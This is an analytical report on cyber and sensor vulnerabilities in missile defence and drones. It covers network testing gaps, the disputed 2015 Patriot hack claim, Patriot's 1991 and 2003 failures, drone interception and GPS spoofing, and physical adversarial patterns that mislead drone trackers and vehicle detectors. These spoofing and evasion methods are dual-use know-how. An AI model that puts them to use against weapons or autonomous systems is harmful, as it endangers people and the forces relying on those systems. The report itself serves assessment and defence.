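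Separate tests of each element can't fully replace a test of the network. C2BMC and a Patriot battery might both keep intruders out, but a false track from a third system could still pass between them as valid data. DOT&E still asks the MDA to keep pooling the results for individual elements, which is reasonable because an intruder has to enter the network through one of them.

Testing the whole network also requires good simulations, because no one can launch a realistic raid of dozens of missiles for every test. The MDA had been developing a digital simulation of the complete system, but it withdrew funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says it cannot fully assess the network's effectiveness without such a tool. Without one, it would also be hard to work out how many missiles would get through after a particular cyberattack.

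DOT&E, which has access to classified results, lists the lack of cyber-survivability data as a significant obstacle to its own assessment, so the uncertainty is not limited to the public. The missing data do not show that the network is weak. DOT&E also repeated a recommendation from the previous year that the MDA complete cyber testing before it delivers new versions to the troops, which suggests that the MDA has sometimes delivered versions before finishing the tests.

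American ships and THAAD batteries engaged Iranian missiles aimed at Israel, THAAD also engaged Houthi missiles, and C2BMC relayed threat information during real attacks. These battles are good evidence that the network functions in a raid. However, DOT&E describes no cyberattack during them, so they provide little evidence of how the network would cope with one.

### The Army's battle command system

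The Army is building a more integrated network of its own. In older air defences, each system had its own radar picture, fire-control logic and command post, so a battery might have missiles ready but be unable to use a neighbour's radar. Laird (2026), in *IBCS at the Crossroads*, calls the seams between these systems "mortal vulnerabilities" when threats arrive from several directions at once.

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) removes that limit. Its command posts connect Patriot launchers with Patriot and Sentinel radars, and the Army is adding other sensors and weapons. IBCS merges data from many sensors into one picture and helps to select a weapon, a principle Williams calls "any-sensor, best-weapon" in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*. He argues that this keeps the defence working under attack. Army Recognition's *Inside How U.S. Army's New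 Integrated Battle Command System Counters Air* (2025) reports that soldiers used IBCS to intercept two cruise missiles in a contested electromagnetic environment during a test on 2 October 2025.

In a stand-alone battery, a false track from a deceived radar mainly affects that battery's decisions. In IBCS, other units also use the radar's data, and a launcher may fire at a target that no radar beside it can see. Other sensors can expose the error, but the software and operators at the command post have to detect the discrepancy.

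Little is public about how well IBCS resists cyberattack. A classified DOT&E report of March 2023 listed deficiencies, and the following year's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* still recommended that the Army correct them and demonstrate the corrections. Neither the public recommendation nor the programme description indicates whether any deficiencies concerned cybersecurity.

New operational tests began in June 2025. According to DOT&E, the plan included cooperative and adversarial assessments on real hardware and software in a simulated battle, and a separate test with live aircraft that combined cyber and electronic warfare. The combined test is especially useful because a real attacker could use jamming to distract a crew from an intrusion. Problems with the simulations delayed DOT&E's assessment of effectiveness until at least early 2026, and the report on the tests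 was to be classified.

Tests of the radars that feed IBCS have gaps too. The first phase of operational tests of the new Sentinel A4 radar did not include a realistic network configuration or any of the weapons that would use its data. The Army moved the cyber and electronic-warfare tests to a second phase, planned for early 2026. Because of the date of a production decision, it also decided to test the radar separately from its main launcher, although the two were due to begin testing at the same place six weeks apart. DOT&E recommended postponing the production decision by three months so that the Army could test the radar and launcher together.

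### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States in January 2025. The project, Golden Dome, will include parts of the existing network, so it may share their weaknesses. Its first stage, due in 2028, will mostly integrate existing systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). New technologies, including directed-energy weapons, are due by 2035.

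The command-and-control system is the part most relevant to false tracks. The first large tests were meant to validate its software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that few specifics are available. Officials have not mentioned a red team in their public remarks, so the praise is not evidence about cybersecurity.

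The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design and refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated that a shield meeting the full presidential order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost of his design at $185 billion and says that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of it. Secrecy makes reconnaissance harder for attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the shield's cybersecurity or settling its cost.

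Two reported plans could make flaws in the system more dangerous. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system. Faster decisions would help against a real missile but could leave people less time to question a false alarm. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the system could also spread to American forces overseas. A flaw in the shared software could then affect both the homeland and troops abroad.

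### Does networking help or hurt?

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018) repeats a Pentagon definition of resilience that requires trustworthy information, missions that are ready for its loss or degradation, and network operators with the means to prevail when things go wrong. Networking mostly helps with the loss of information, because one radar can cover for another, but it makes information harder to trust, because each unit depends on data it did not collect.

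Suppose, using invented figures, that ten sensors each have an independent 5% chance of being under an attacker's control. The chance that the attacker controls all ten, and so can blind the network completely, is practically zero. But there is a 40% chance that the attacker controls at least one, which might be enough to create a false track. If the network accepts a track only when two sensors report it, the attacker needs at least two, and the chance falls to about 9%.

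The stricter rule makes it easier for an attacker to hide a missile. If only two sensors can see the missile, the attacker can hide it by suppressing either one, which has about a 10% chance of success. Under the looser rule, the attacker would have to suppress both, which has a 0.25% chance. Defenders against nuclear missiles will probably prefer the looser rule, since a missed warhead is far worse than a wasted interceptor. The choice is harder for a system that also shoots at aircraft, because it can kill a friendly crew if it wrongly labels their aircraft hostile.

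The network's sensors are not fully independent, because many share software or report through C2BMC. If C2BMC failed, ships and batteries with their own radars could still fight, though with less warning. It is therefore worth keeping those radars, and training crews to question the shared tracking data, even when the network works well.

Zero trust, an approach that checks every user and device at each request, could stop an intruder from moving freely between systems. DOT&E observed in fiscal 2022 that even partial use of zero trust, with well-trained defenders, could help units carry out their missions during a cyberattack. But zero trust verifies who sent the data, not whether the data are true, so a genuine radar that accepts a false signal would still pass the check.

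Someone with no access to the network could therefore still get in by radio. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E repeated its earlier warning about simple radio attacks, though it did not say that they affected missile defence. An armed group might be able to disrupt one receiver, but faking a long-range missile would be much harder, because the fake would have to appear in the right place on several radars and produce a launch signal for the infrared satellites.

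## An alleged hack of German Patriot missiles and Patriot's documented failures

In the tests described so far, the attackers worked for the weapon's owner. In July 2015 *Behörden Spiegel*, a German newspaper for civil servants, reported an alleged real attack, in which German Patriot batteries in Turkey had carried out unexplained commands. Germany had stationed the batteries near the Syrian border in 2013 to help defend Turkey, a NATO ally.

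The alleged hack remains unproven, but Patriot has well-documented failures that involved no attacker. In 1991 a rounding error stopped a battery from tracking an incoming missile, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. These accidents are the best public evidence of what happens when a missile-defence system's data are wrong.

### What the newspaper reported

*Has Germany's Patriot missile system been hacked?* (Abbany, 2015), an article for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, dates the commands to late 2014 or early 2015. The newspaper suggested two weak points: the Sensor-Shooter Interoperability (SSI), which exchanges data in real time between the launcher and its control system, and a computer chip that controls the missile's guidance. An early English report, The Local's *'Hackers' give orders to German missile battery*, describes both as speculation by the newspaper and adds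 that it was unclear what the commands were.

The German defence ministry denied the story. "This story doesn't exist," a spokesman told Abbany, adding that the ministry had looked into it "intensively" and found no evidence. The spokesman thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could penetrate such an isolated military network, but admitted that few systems are completely secure.

Uwe Proll, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, stood by the report. He said the information came from a source still active within the "German armed forces sector". His staff had held the information for about three months while they investigated other weapons. Patriot took up only "four or five lines" of an article about aircraft, drones and other military equipment. Proll also suggested, as a hypothesis, that someone might have tampered with chips before they were installed, and he suspected China.

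Sandro Gaycken, an IT security expert who had advised the German government, called the focus on China "complete nonsense", arguing that every chip is made there and many others know how to exploit the flaws. He had heard that the Patriot incident did not happen, but he thought such a hack was conceivable because military systems use commercial components with the usual flaws, and intelligence services know how to get malicious software into computers with no outside connection.

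### How the claim spread

Later accounts often made the story sound more certain. Three days after Abbany published the denial, The Hacker News' *German Missile System Hacked; 'Unexplained' Commands Executed Remotely* (2015) said that this was no longer about weapons being hackable "but being HACKED!" SC Media, a trade publication, ran the headline *Foreign hackers briefly commandeer German missile systems*, although the article's first sentence said "reportedly". The article also cited experts who thought such a hack could, for example, make a missile fire at an unintended target, though nobody had alleged that this happened in Turkey.

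*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, later repeated the claim, saying that the missiles "were reported to have been hacked in 2015". It cited The Hacker News and the magazine Computerworld but left out the ministry's denial. It also described "two types of vulnerability" that reports "indicate", though the newspaper had only speculated about these two weak points.

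*Alleged hacking of Patriot missiles (2014-2015)*, van Benthem and Lahmann's entry in an online guide to international cyber law, is more careful. It lists the attacker and the purpose as unknown and includes the denial. But its references make the claim look better supported than it is. It cites Computerworld, Deutsche Welle and the Chatham House paper, which relied on Computerworld. All of them lead back to the same few lines in *Behörden Spiegel*, and no one has confirmed the claim.

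### What the allegation can support

The report is at most evidence that someone in or near the German armed forces told a journalist that Patriot batteries had behaved strangely. Proll's account relied on one anonymous source and included no log or description of a command. The source could still be right. The ministry had an obvious motive to deny a breach, and it also offered nothing that outsiders could check.

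That October, Neu, Hunko and colleagues (2015), members of the German parliament, put 50 questions to the government on behalf of the opposition Left party in *Krieg im „Cyber-Raum“* ("War in Cyberspace"). One question was about compromised components in systems that control weapons, but none mentioned Patriot. The omission is weak evidence against the story, because most of the questions were about Germany's own plans for cyber operations.

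Even if the story is true, it should not count as an example of non-state hackers hijacking a weapon. None of these accounts mentions a missile leaving its launcher or an outsider choosing a target. The only suspect Proll named was a state, and tampering with chips before installation is well beyond most armed groups.

An ordinary malfunction could also explain the strange behaviour. GAO auditors found that operators of some weapons regarded unexplained crashes as normal, and Patriot has failed in ways that baffled its crews.

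### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery defending the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

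When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next. It then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer discarded the missile's echoes.

The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software had to convert the count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. GAO's figures match a stored value of about 0.0999999046, which made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

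The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second. The accumulated error was therefore:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A missile moving at 2,000 metres per second covers about 687 metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move from the target after different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
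|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres.)

A slow clock does not always cause this problem. If all the times the computer used had contained the same error, the intervals between them would still have been correct. The conversion error must have affected some of the times more than others, but GAO does not explain why.

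Engineers at the Army's Patriot Project Office learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours, and a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grew in proportion to running time, a Patriot would lose the ability to track Scuds after about 20 hours, but the Army did not do this calculation before the attack. Officials assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours or more, because the Army had designed Patriot to move often and shoot at aircraft in Europe.

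The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, blames the distance between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. The Army did not tell crews in its warning that Patriot could become unable to track incoming missiles after running for about 20 hours, and the engineers did not realise that crews ran it for so long. An attacker who knew about the error could have exploited it without hacking, by launching a missile after a battery had run for more than 20 hours. GAO gives no indication that Iraq knew. A non-state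 group with rockets and a leaked fault report would need much less technical skill to exploit such an error than to break into the computer.

Someone who did have access could cause a similar failure by corrupting the system's time. The crew would have trouble noticing, since the radar would still be working and the only symptom might be a missile that the system did not track. The Patriot would then fail to intercept that missile, but nothing in the Dhahran failure would help an attacker make a Patriot fire.

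### The Tornado

The accidents of 2003 are closer to hijacking, because Patriots fired at aircraft that no commander wanted to hit. During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

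The computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types used around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The battery sent the encrypted "friend or foe" challenge and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, probably a failed power supply. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

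The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Seeing it would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

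The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that those rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without a working transponder. The British account is more useful for judging security, because a safe system has to allow for a transponder failing or being jammed.

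A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how the launch happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

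Hawley (2017) gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. He is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the 2003 accidents. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the computers stay in automatic mode but prevented them from firing until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

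In Hawley's account, the interceptor then searched for the missile with its own radar seeker. It found the F/A-18 instead.

In both versions, the operators believed in a missile that wasn't there, but the versions differ on whether the command centre meant to fire. Hawley's is more worrying for security because a false track, which usually gives an interceptor nothing to hit, led to the destruction of a real aircraft that happened to be nearby. The second look also provided little protection in his account, because bringing the launchers to ready was in effect the order to fire.

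The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. If that happened here, the batteries' reports had the same cause, so neither confirmed the other.

The two accidents also suggest different remedies. The battery that shot down the Tornado was too isolated, and more connections would probably have helped its crew. The batteries involved in the loss of the F/A-18 were already connected and reinforced one another's mistake, so more connections would have helped only if they brought information from an independent source, such as a different type of sensor.

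### Why the crews trusted the computer

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. But the panel found that the batteries' operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel argued that this approach suited a heavy missile attack, not the conditions in Iraq, where coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

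Those numbers matter because a warning's reliability depends on how common the real threat is. Suppose the computer misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate). Over 41,000 flights, it would make about four such errors. With nine real missiles, about 30% of its missile warnings would be false. With 400, only 1% would be. A crew would be right to trust the warnings only in the second case, even though the computer would be equally good at telling aircraft from missiles in both. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

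The Army had reason to expect such mistakes because earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that this information did not get into the operators' training or procedures. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about the dangers of relying on automatic mode. He blames Patriot's apparent success in the Gulf War for a culture of "trusting the system without question".

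Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. The general who commissioned Hawley's study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgement, and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

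Patriot's design gave operators little opportunity to use their judgement. The system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. Hawley describes this mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

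For this reason Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did what the Army had taught them. ARI similarly argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to adversaries in autonomous weapons in general are design problems that the operator cannot fix later, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled by the time a weapon enters service.

### What changed afterwards

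After White's death, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to switch to manual firing, and War on the Rocks credits this change with ending the friendly-fire incidents. The evidence for that is weak. Hawley reports that the Air Force also barred the batteries from firing without approval, even in self-defence, and that the batteries launched no more missiles in the campaign. There were no further ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned whether crews could have stopped one under the new rules. Hawley thinks getting approval would often have taken too long.

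The Army later added more oversight to firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But DOT&E found in 2013 that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The unit in that test had also lost many experienced operators to transfers. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

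Mistaken identity also occurs with weapons other than Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that its crew had taken for a Houthi cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 in December. The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

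### From accident to attack

The accidents are good evidence of what could happen in the last stages of an attack. At Dhahran, a wrong number in the computer was enough to stop a battery from defending the people near it. In 2003, wrong tracks got past both the software and the crews and led to launches, even though everyone involved was trying to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. If an attacker managed to put a convincing false track on a Patriot crew's screen, the crew might reject it, but the defenders could not rely on that.

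The accidents reveal much less about the earlier stages, because the errors arose inside the system or from its own radars. The accidents did not test the defences that determine how hard it would be for an attacker to cause such errors.

An attacker who wanted to hit a particular aircraft would also have to control the conditions that led to the accidental shootdowns. Those shootdowns were rare, with two in about 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000. The loss of the Tornado required overly broad criteria, a dead transponder, a missing code, poor communications and a flight path that resembled a missile's, all within about a minute. An outsider might cause one of these conditions, for example by jamming a radio link, but would have little influence over the rest.

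An armed group that did not care which aircraft a Patriot hit could try to make accidents more likely by adding to the confusion during a busy air campaign. This would take much less skill than a hijacking, but it would be unreliable, and the group might never know whether it had contributed to an accident.

Accident rates are a poor guide to the risk of attack. An attacker can wait for the worst moment and repeat whatever works, while accidents happen by chance. However, accidents can also result from combinations of faults that no outsider could arrange.

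Attackers could also benefit from the defenders' reaction. After two mistaken shootdowns, the Air Force restricted Patriot so severely that, in Hawley's view, it took the system out of combat. A group that persuaded commanders their missile defences were unreliable might prompt similar restrictions without controlling a launcher. Even a false claim of a hack might help if commanders believed it.

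Telling an accident from an attack requires good records, and Patriot's have often been poor. In 1991 the system had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders would shut it down. The Defense Science Board found that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents, even with full access to the people and equipment involved. If German batteries did behave strangely in Turkey, investigators would have needed detailed logs from the time to tell a hacker's command from a software fault.

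## Drones that were intercepted, misled or captured

Four drone incidents between 2008 and 2012 left better evidence than the Patriot story from Turkey, which gave outsiders nothing to examine. The evidence included a nearly intact spy aircraft and a laptop full of recorded video. Drones are also more exposed than a missile battery, because a remotely flown aircraft sends video to the ground, receives commands by radio and usually works out its position from satellite signals. There is no evidence that an outsider gained control of a weapon in any of the four incidents. The clearest case of outside control was an experiment in which researchers forced an unarmed drone towards the ground.

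### Predator video in Iraq

In December 2008, American forces captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from US drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. The drones were Predators, which can carry missiles. The Wall Street Journal broke the story a year later. It reported that Shiite fighters regularly intercepted the video with commercial programs that cost as little as $26, according to the excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009).

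Some of the drones transmitted their video unencrypted, so the militants, like anyone in range with a suitable receiver, could record it without breaking into any system. The developer of one program told the Journal that he had designed it to capture music, photos and other files that people download, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009).

The militants had read a weapon's data, which is the easiest of the four effects to achieve. AFP reported no evidence that they could control the drones or interfere with their flights, and receiving a broadcast does not in itself let someone send commands. The video was still useful, because someone who can see what a drone's camera is watching may be able to leave before a strike.

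*Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) cites a report that senior military officials had dismissed the risk from this weakness in 2004. Fixing it was slow because the system was a decade old and adding encryption meant upgrading several components of the link between the drones and the ground. American officials described the militants as Iranian-backed, but a group would be unlikely to need a state's help to use a $26 program.

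### Malware at Creech

In September 2011, the US Air Force found malicious software at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones. The first report, on a Wired blog and summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a program in the drones' ground stations that recorded the operators' keystrokes and was proving hard to remove, though no leak of classified information had been confirmed.

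The Air Force disputed this. It called the program a "credential stealer", which collects usernames and passwords, and considered it a common nuisance rather than a threat to operations. According to Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011), the Air Force also said the program was not designed to transmit data or video, but did not say whether anyone had removed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the infected computers were part of the ground control system but separate from the system that flies the aircraft.

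Keyloggers and credential stealers can both collect passwords, so the dispute over which one the program was matters less than whether the passwords could reach an outsider and whether the infected computers could command a drone. The Air Force said the computers could not, and nothing public contradicts that. At most, then, the program read data, and there is no evidence that anyone received what it collected.

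The incident is still good evidence that malware can cross an air gap. The malware was on stand-alone systems, and the Air Force detected it on portable hard drives approved for moving information between systems, according to a press release in Dark Reading, *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011). If common malware could get that far, perhaps by accident, an attacker targeting the drones might have used the same route.

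### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone operated by the CIA. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, reports that the aircraft had only minor damage to its undercarriage, probably from a rough landing. Nobody disputes that Iran captured the drone, but there is disagreement about how Iran did it.

The hijacking claim comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. In his account, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. They then sent false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He said they had learned from drones that came down earlier.

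A senior American official called Iran's claim to have hijacked the drone "ludicrous" in a statement to Fox News. Several American specialists also doubted it, saying in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. One difficulty is that American military receivers can use an encrypted GPS signal, which Iran would have had to defeat or block.

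Iran and the United States both had reasons to misrepresent how the drone was lost, since Iran gained prestige from a hijacking and the United States would rather have lost it to a malfunction. The light damage fits a guided landing better than a shootdown, but a faulty drone might also have come down gently on autopilot. When WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* appeared the following year, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran got the drone intact.

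If the engineer was right, Iran chose where the drone landed by feeding it false data. However, the RQ-170 was unarmed, so no weapon was hijacked, and the attacker was a state. The capture could still help with later attacks, because it allows engineers to study the aircraft's receivers and software.

### The White Sands experiment

Six months later, a team from the University of Texas showed that part of the Iranian story was possible, at least against a civilian drone. Congress had told the aviation regulator to prepare to open American airspace to commercial drones by 2015, and the team worried that false GPS signals would endanger these drones. The Department of Homeland Security invited the researchers to test their equipment at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012.

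The team transmitted false signals from half a mile away while the drone hovered. The signals made the drone's GPS receiver show that it was rising straight up, so the autopilot flew it down to compensate. The researchers controlled its movement this way without sending it any commands, and they repeated the takeover several times, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*.

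The drone's manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, sold it with a backup mode that does not use GPS and presented this mode as a defence against spoofing. The testers switched it off because they wanted a drone that relied on GPS, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The experiment therefore did not test the backup mode, and the drone may have been easier to mislead without it.

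The White Sands test is the clearest example among the four cases of an outsider feeding false data to an aircraft, but it involved no weapon. It also does not confirm Iran's account, because the researchers spoofed civilian signals at short range and with the owner's consent.

### How a receiver can reject a false signal

A GPS receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and calculates its position from those times. Civilian GPS uses a published signal format, and the signals are very faint when they reach Earth. A nearby transmitter can therefore imitate them and drown them out.

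Authentication makes signals harder to fake. The sender adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver rejects signals without it. Encrypting the whole signal, as military GPS does, has a similar effect. Neither method stops jamming, and an attacker could still record genuine signals and retransmit them, although the receiver may detect the delay.

Comparing sensors makes a deception harder to sustain. At White Sands, a pressure altimeter would have shown the drone descending while its GPS receiver reported a climb. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, also work without outside signals. Their weakness is that small errors build up. If an accelerometer has a constant error *a*, the error in position after time *t* is roughly:

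½ × *a* × *t*²

A hypothetical error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration would put the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Inertial sensors are therefore good at detecting a sudden jump in GPS position but poor at detecting a slow drift. A camera that matches the ground against a stored map can detect the drift if the ground is visible.

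Even flawless software can steer an aircraft the wrong way if the sensors supply false data. This limits every defence that concentrates on software, including the mathematically verified software of a helicopter backed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### A pattern that draws a drone closer

An attacker can also mislead cameras, even though they do not depend on satellites or radio. Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The software draws a box around the person in each video frame and moves the drone to keep the box at its original size, which normally keeps the drone at a constant distance.

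Some drones that follow a person judge their distance by the size of the box their software draws around that person. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a patterned umbrella. The pattern makes the software draw too small a box, as if the person had moved away, so the drone flies closer. If the box is half as tall as it should be, a drone following from ten metres will close to about five.

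The researchers first tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew completely. They always drew it close enough to capture it, crash it or attack its sensors. They then demonstrated captures or crashes with three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without access to the models inside them.

The pattern was designed to give consistent results from one frame to the next, so that software that checks for sudden changes would have trouble detecting it. A laser rangefinder might expose the trick because it measures distance directly.

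The drones in these tests were small and normally follow people from within 20 metres. Many weapons track targets from much farther away, often by radar or heat. The umbrella would be a poor defence against a drone carrying explosives, since it brings the drone nearer to the person holding it. But the tests show that someone can influence an autonomous machine's movements through its camera alone.

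### Hiding vehicles from target recognition

Weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets face a related problem. Researchers can compute a pattern that, when printed and placed on a vehicle's roof, makes a recognition program less confident that it is looking at a vehicle. These attacks mostly hide objects, which is much less serious than hijacking a drone but could protect an armed group's vehicles.

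Such patterns work very well in edited images. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patterns against a detector whose inner workings they fully knew. Digitally adding one to vehicle roofs cut the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 56% to 6%. However, a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so about 70% of the drop came from covering part of the roof with almost anything.

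The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level when printed patterns were filmed from about 40 metres up. At a second location, filmed from about 60 metres up, it fell to between 21% and 75%. The detector can still detect a vehicle with lower confidence. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper, so the measurements may be older than their own paper.

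Stricter tests have found smaller effects. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used only colours their printer could reproduce, flat panels found on real vehicles and details visible from the air. They also compared each computed decal with a control of the same size. On the four vehicle detectors they tested, the computed decals succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the controls.

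The decals did somewhat better against software that labels each pixel of an image, with a success rate of about 12% in simulation. The researchers detected no effect when they tested printed decals physically, but the test was too small to rule out success rates of 13.3% or lower.

Camouflaging more of the vehicle may work better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% in physical tests against three families of recognition models, lower than in simulation. The tests used a 1:18 scale model of a car. On a full-size vehicle, mud and shadows can obscure the camouflage, and an attacker would have to apply it accurately to the whole vehicle.

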